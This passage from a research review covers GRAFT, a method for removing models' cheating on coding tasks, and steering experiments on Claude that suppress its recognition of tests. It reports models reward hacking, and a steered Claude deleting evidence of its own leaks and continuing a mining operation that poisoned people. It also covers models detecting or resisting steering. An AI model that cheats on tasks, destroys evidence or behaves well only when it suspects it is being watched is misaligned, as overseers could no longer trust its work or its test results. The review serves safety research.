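The largest experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of other models' attempts at coding tasks. Half of the records contained cheating, and the researchers labelled a fifth of the cheating records. When prompted to cheat, the finished GRAFT model cheated on none of 99 new tasks, while the original model and one trained only on honest records each cheated on about 30%, and GRAFT without routing cheated on about 80%. GRAFT also beat an inoculation adapter, which learns from the labelled cheating first and then stays frozen while a second adapter learns from the other records.

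These large differences appeared only when the prompt asked for cheating. Without that request, most methods cheated on fewer than 5% of tasks, and GRAFT without routing solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT did. Each method had only one training run. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that refusing to cheat when told to is not always desirable, because the model is ignoring an instruction.

### Why GRAFT works, and when it fails

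Undetected cheating still earns a high reward and updates the retain adapter, so it isn't obvious why so little of it remains. In the number game, the model had already learned to replace the test and had little to gain from trying anything else. This can't explain the results of the 32-billion-parameter experiment, where the training records were fixed, or of the toy tasks in which undetected cheating continued throughout training.

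In those cases, the forget adapter may already make undetected cheating likely, which leaves less for the retain adapter to learn. It may also take a larger share of each update because it already contains features related to cheating. Ward and colleagues use "absorption" only for this second effect, whereas Cloud and colleagues' account covers both. Evidence for the second effect is weak here, because in informal tests on the toy tasks the gradients did not separate between the adapters as clearly as they had between Spanish and English.

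GRAFT fails if what the forget adapter learns from flagged cheating doesn't carry over to the unflagged kinds. It can also reduce performance, because honest answers update both adapters and deleting the forget adapter removes part of what the model learned from them. If the model starts cheating on every attempt, it produces no honest answers to learn from. This happened in a harder version of a sorting task, where a reward penalty did slightly better. A developer can combine the two methods, for example by using one monitor for penalties and another for routing.

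Each answer takes about as much computation as in ordinary training with adapters of the same size, although an efficient version needs custom code. In some toy tasks, cheating disappeared from the final model only after training continued beyond the point where the reward levelled off.

Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which a reward penalty leads to undetected cheating, so their results don't show how common that problem is. Their monitors for reinforcement learning were simple rules with simple blind spots. A developer would more likely use a language model, whose mistakes could be much less regular.

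## Perturbing frontier models: safety tests, detection and recovery

Most of the experiments so far used models with public weights, but Anthropic has been perturbing its own production models since 2024.

### Golden Gate Claude

For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public use a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the sparse autoencoder feature for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the model, when asked how to spend $10, recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and that it wrote a love story about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison (2024) reports in *Golden Gate Claude* that the model's first suggestion for a pet pelican's name was "Golden Gate".

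Anthropic stressed that it had neither prompted nor fine-tuned the model to do this, and called the intervention "a precise, surgical change". Although the change to the activations was precise, the bridge turned up in answers to most questions, relevant or not. A company that wants to use steering in practice needs its effects to be more specific.

### Does the model behave well because it recognises the test?

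One such use is to check safety tests. Researchers often test a model with a honeypot, a made-up scenario in which it could apparently get away with something unethical. A good result means less if the model behaved well only because it recognised the test. On one set of 100 honeypots, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took a misaligned action, but over 80% of the time it mentioned that it might be in a test.

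Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for this model describes an attempt to find out how it would behave without that recognition. The researchers collected 14 vectors that might represent it:

- Four were sparse autoencoder features that had become more active on misalignment tests over the course of training. One had the label "fake or suspicious content".
- Six were features that the researchers found in less systematic ways, for example by looking at what was active when the model mentioned a test. One had the label "living in a simulation or dream".
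- Four were differences between pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" minus "The following is a real scenario".

They steered the model in the direction opposite to each vector at every token. They tuned the strengths by hand to get the largest visible effect without badly damaging the text, and excluded garbled transcripts from the results.

| Test | Mentions of a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
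|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | At most 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | At most a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

All 14 vectors made the model mention testing less often on the honeypots. In one scenario, the model plays a company's AI assistant that has been leaking confidential techniques to students, and a compliance scan is about to reveal this. The model refused to delete the evidence when it was not steered. With one vector inhibited, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files, without writing anything about whether it should.

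As a control, the researchers steered with ten random features. These reduced mentions of testing by less and caused no misaligned actions, so the result depends on the direction of steering, not just its strength. The control matches the ten chosen features more closely than the four prompt-based vectors, because the random features had the same length as the chosen ones, while the researchers scaled the prompt-based vectors separately.

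The samples are also small. A result of 0 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so if only one or two misaligned actions occurred with a vector applied, the vector may have had no effect. Eight or nine are too many to dismiss as chance. On the sabotage test, a few percent of 50 prompts is only one or a few responses.

Anthropic also steered the model during longer audits, in which another AI model sets up a scenario and plays it out over many turns. One scenario put Claude in charge of mining equipment in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Without steering, Claude said the scenario looked like a test and declined to take part. When Anthropic inhibited the "fake or suspicious content" feature, Claude kept maximising production after learning that arsenic in the river had poisoned 47 people. Across the audits, the model misbehaved mostly by going along with harmful instructions,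 and it did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

### What inhibiting a vector can show

These experiments show that the vectors influence Sonnet 4.5's statements about testing and, on some tests, its behaviour. They don't establish how often it would misbehave in real use. The 8–9% figure could be too low if inhibiting a vector leaves some of the model's recognition of testing intact, or too high if it damages the model's judgement. Anthropic says the perturbation may have degraded the model's reasoning in the file-deletion example.

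A vector could also mix recognition of tests with something closer to ethics. Anthropic considers this unlikely, because neither the prompt pairs nor the texts that activate the features mention good or bad behaviour. But feature labels based on such texts can mislead, as they did with Anthropic's social bias features.

To check whether the model uses these features without steering, the researchers examined 1,000 ordinary responses from an earlier version. Among responses that didn't mention testing, the activity of the four features from training predicted which ones were misaligned slightly better than chance. This is some evidence that the features matter in normal operation, but they explain little of the variation in misalignment.

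The earlier version was also easier to push into misbehaviour. Anthropic concludes that later training improved the model's behaviour in ways that don't depend on recognising tests. That may be right, but almost every vector eliminated mentions of testing in the earlier version, so the inhibition may have worked less well on the final version.

Even if recognizing a test does restrain the model, the model isn't necessarily scheming. Anthropic points out that recognition could just remind it of its ethical principles.

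### Later system cards

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. It found "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*. According to thezvi, steering made the model mention tests less often but had little effect on its unspoken awareness of them. If so, a drop in mentions is weak evidence that the intervention worked. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes a similar test on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 still describes the behavioural effects of test awareness as modest, although the model's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use.

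The white-box section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, relies on reading activations instead of changing them. Its main tool is a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a written description. In one audit, the model spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become dependent on it. Nobody had mentioned grading, but the descriptions included phrases such as "reward-model scoring example". In other cases, the descriptions suggested that the model had identified the situation as a test and misbehaved anyway. A description gives much more detail than a single feature, but it can't show how the model would have behaved if the activation had lacked that content.

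cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes this complaint about the card for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge model found that internal awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema argues that the card gives almost no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

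*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) does give a number, from a much simpler experiment that added one line to a honeypot's prompt, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed (57% to 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative, and the line may also have worked as a hint to behave. Still, a 27-point drop in one environment is hard to call "modest", at least for the newest model.

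### Do models notice an added vector?

Steering a model to ignore signs of a test could backfire if the model notices the steering. In 2025, Lindsey at Anthropic tested whether models can notice steering, using a method called concept injection. The researcher adds a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream, then asks the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

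Ordinary steering would make the model talk about bread, but it gives the model no obvious reason to say that somebody has tampered with its thoughts. That is why the yes-or-no part of the answer is interesting. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a success rate of about 20% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, with almost no false alarms.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) injected the concept during an earlier part of the conversation and removed the vector before asking the model about it, so any trace of it could remain only in the stored keys and values that later tokens attend to. By default, the injection had a negligible effect on the model's answers, but the model detected many injections after reading a document that explained how such detection could work.

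*Steering Awareness* (2025) describes training a model to report injections, with target answers such as "I detect an injected thought about [concept]". *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tests models that take images as well as text.

| Model | Detected the injection | Named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | About 20% (overall success rate) | – | About 0% |
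| Model in *Latent Introspection*, with the explanatory document | 39.9% | – | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained to detect steering | 95.5% | – | 0% |
| Best-reported result in *Did I See It or Think It?* | – | 31.3% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61% | 3.3% | 0% |

The figure for the trained Qwen model comes from *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), which warns that fine-tuning may install a mechanism for this one task instead of revealing an ability the model already had.

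The last row shows why detecting an injection and identifying it need separate scores. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of concept injections, compared with 9% of random ones, but it almost never named the right concept. It named the concept more often (8.7%) when the researchers injected it and asked only for the first word that came to mind. The injections didn't make it agree more often with unrelated false statements, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the 61%.

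*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found the same split in nearly 88,000 trials on Qwen and Llama models. The models could detect an anomaly but often guessed a common word when asked to identify it. The detection rates exclude incoherent answers, which strong injections often cause. One possible explanation is that the vector changes what the model expects to read. With "bread" injected, an ordinary sentence about something else would be slightly surprising, and the model could report that surprise without access to its own activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* accepts that models detect injections and asks whether they represent their own states or just react to an irregularity and report it.

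In these experiments, researchers ask the model directly, and none of the experiments shows that a model notices steering unprompted and changes its behaviour as a result. However, if a model being steered in a safety test had even a vague sense that something was off, that might be enough to interfere with the test.

### Recovering while the vector is still there

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, looked for unprompted reactions to steering. They gave five models 38 requests for explanations, such as how to calculate a probability, and added the vector for an unrelated feature at every token. In one example, when they steered Llama 3.3 70B towards body positions, it began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation,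 apart from a stray reference to Snell's law of optics.

A judge model split each response wherever the steered model explicitly started again, and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. The researchers set the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts averaged about 30. Llama 3.3 70B started again in 7.4% of responses and improved in about half of those, or 3.8% of all responses. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, stayed below 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials.

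The obvious explanation for the restarts is that nonsense in the text the model has just written triggers them. To test this, the researchers gave the opening of a steered response to the same model without steering. The unsteered model restarted 7 to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model in the matching comparison, and about 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded. So the model doesn't need to detect the steering vector inside itself to restart.

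It is harder to explain how the model stays on topic afterwards, with the vector still pushing. The researchers compared three kinds of steered text from 447 recoveries, using a separate relevance score:

| Text before the steered continuation | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text written without steering, as long as the model's own correction | 30.4 |
| The model's own correction | 54.5 |

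On-topic text accounts for only about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues treat the rest as the main thing to explain, but some of it may be a selection effect. The third row is drawn only from recoveries, and a response counts as a recovery only if its final attempt scored better than its first.

McKenzie and colleagues also found 26 features whose activity differed between on-topic and off-topic answers. Setting them to zero lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while setting random features to zero gave a rate of 4.2%. The features therefore contribute to recovery, but most of it still occurs without them.

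Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction made it start again more often but didn't raise the share of restarts that succeeded. Instructing Llama 3.3 70B to get back on track when it went off topic raised its recovery rate to 14.8%.

A recovery rate of 3.8% is only a small obstacle to steering. But the study counts only explicit restarts, so it would miss cases where the model gradually returned to the topic without one, or where later layers dampened the perturbation, as in the basins described earlier. It also can't separate the effect of size from differences in training, since only one large model showed the behaviour.

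### Will steering keep working as models grow?

The answer matters beyond research. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that in a narrow set of cases it would steer Claude Fable 5 away from helping develop frontier models, without telling the user. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* recounts that Anthropic dropped the secrecy within 48 hours after an angry reaction. When a request triggers that safeguard, users now see the system switch to a less capable model.

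*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post from 2026, argues that people who rely on steering should prepare for it to fail. If the steering is too weak, the model recovers, and if it is too strong, the model becomes incoherent. The post predicts that the range in between will shrink as models improve, until no strength works.

The author had Claude run a small test on Gemma 3 models of different sizes. The question was "What type of bird is a caracara?", and the right answer is a falcon. The steering vector was the activation at "owl" minus the activation at "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara. At each steering strength, Claude measured how often the answer contained "owl" and how well the model did on five simple Python problems. The smaller models gave the wrong answer while they could still write code, but the larger ones became incoherent before they said "owl". Two more questions,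 about a capital city and a planet, showed the same trend in the three smallest models.

This is very little evidence. It consists of three questions, five coding problems and, for each vector, a single pair of prompts with no averaging. The "owl" vector also pointed away from "hawk", which wasn't the right answer.

Commenters under the post raised several of these problems. One compared the method to 14th-century surgery and said the post would need to show why better methods can't keep up with larger models. For instance, simple addition might push a large model's activations outside their normal range, while a more careful method would not. Others recommended steering at more layers and using more varied questions. One commenter was developing a method that works through the weights and reported no clear decline across Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

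The author accepts much of this and suspects that false facts are especially hard to steer towards, because larger models recall facts through more layers with more redundancy. That would explain the result without assuming that the model is aware of being steered. It would also limit what we can conclude from the test about safety evaluations, since "this is a test" is a vague inference from context, while "a caracara is a falcon" is a fact the model has stored. But a model that detects many separate clues that it is being tested may represent that conclusion just as redundantly.

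Other evidence on size is mixed. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ali and colleagues in which difference-in-means vectors became less effective in larger Llama 2 models. But on AxBench, such vectors scored slightly higher on Gemma-2-9B than on Gemma-2-2B, and Cao and colleagues' misalignment vectors worked at least as well in the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 as in the 4-billion one. Anthropic's vectors still changed the behaviour of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which are far more capable than any Gemma 3 model. A simple vector may well fail on particular targets, but these results don't suggest that steering in general is about to stop working.

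The post's argument about timing is weaker still. It notes that test awareness went from a curiosity in Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to a serious problem for evaluators within about two years. It suggests that resistance to steering could develop as quickly, but gives no reason to expect the two rates to be similar.

The author's best reply is that if the critics are right, and steering works on each new generation of models only because somebody has found a better method in time, then any safety plan that depends on steering also depends on that research continuing to succeed.
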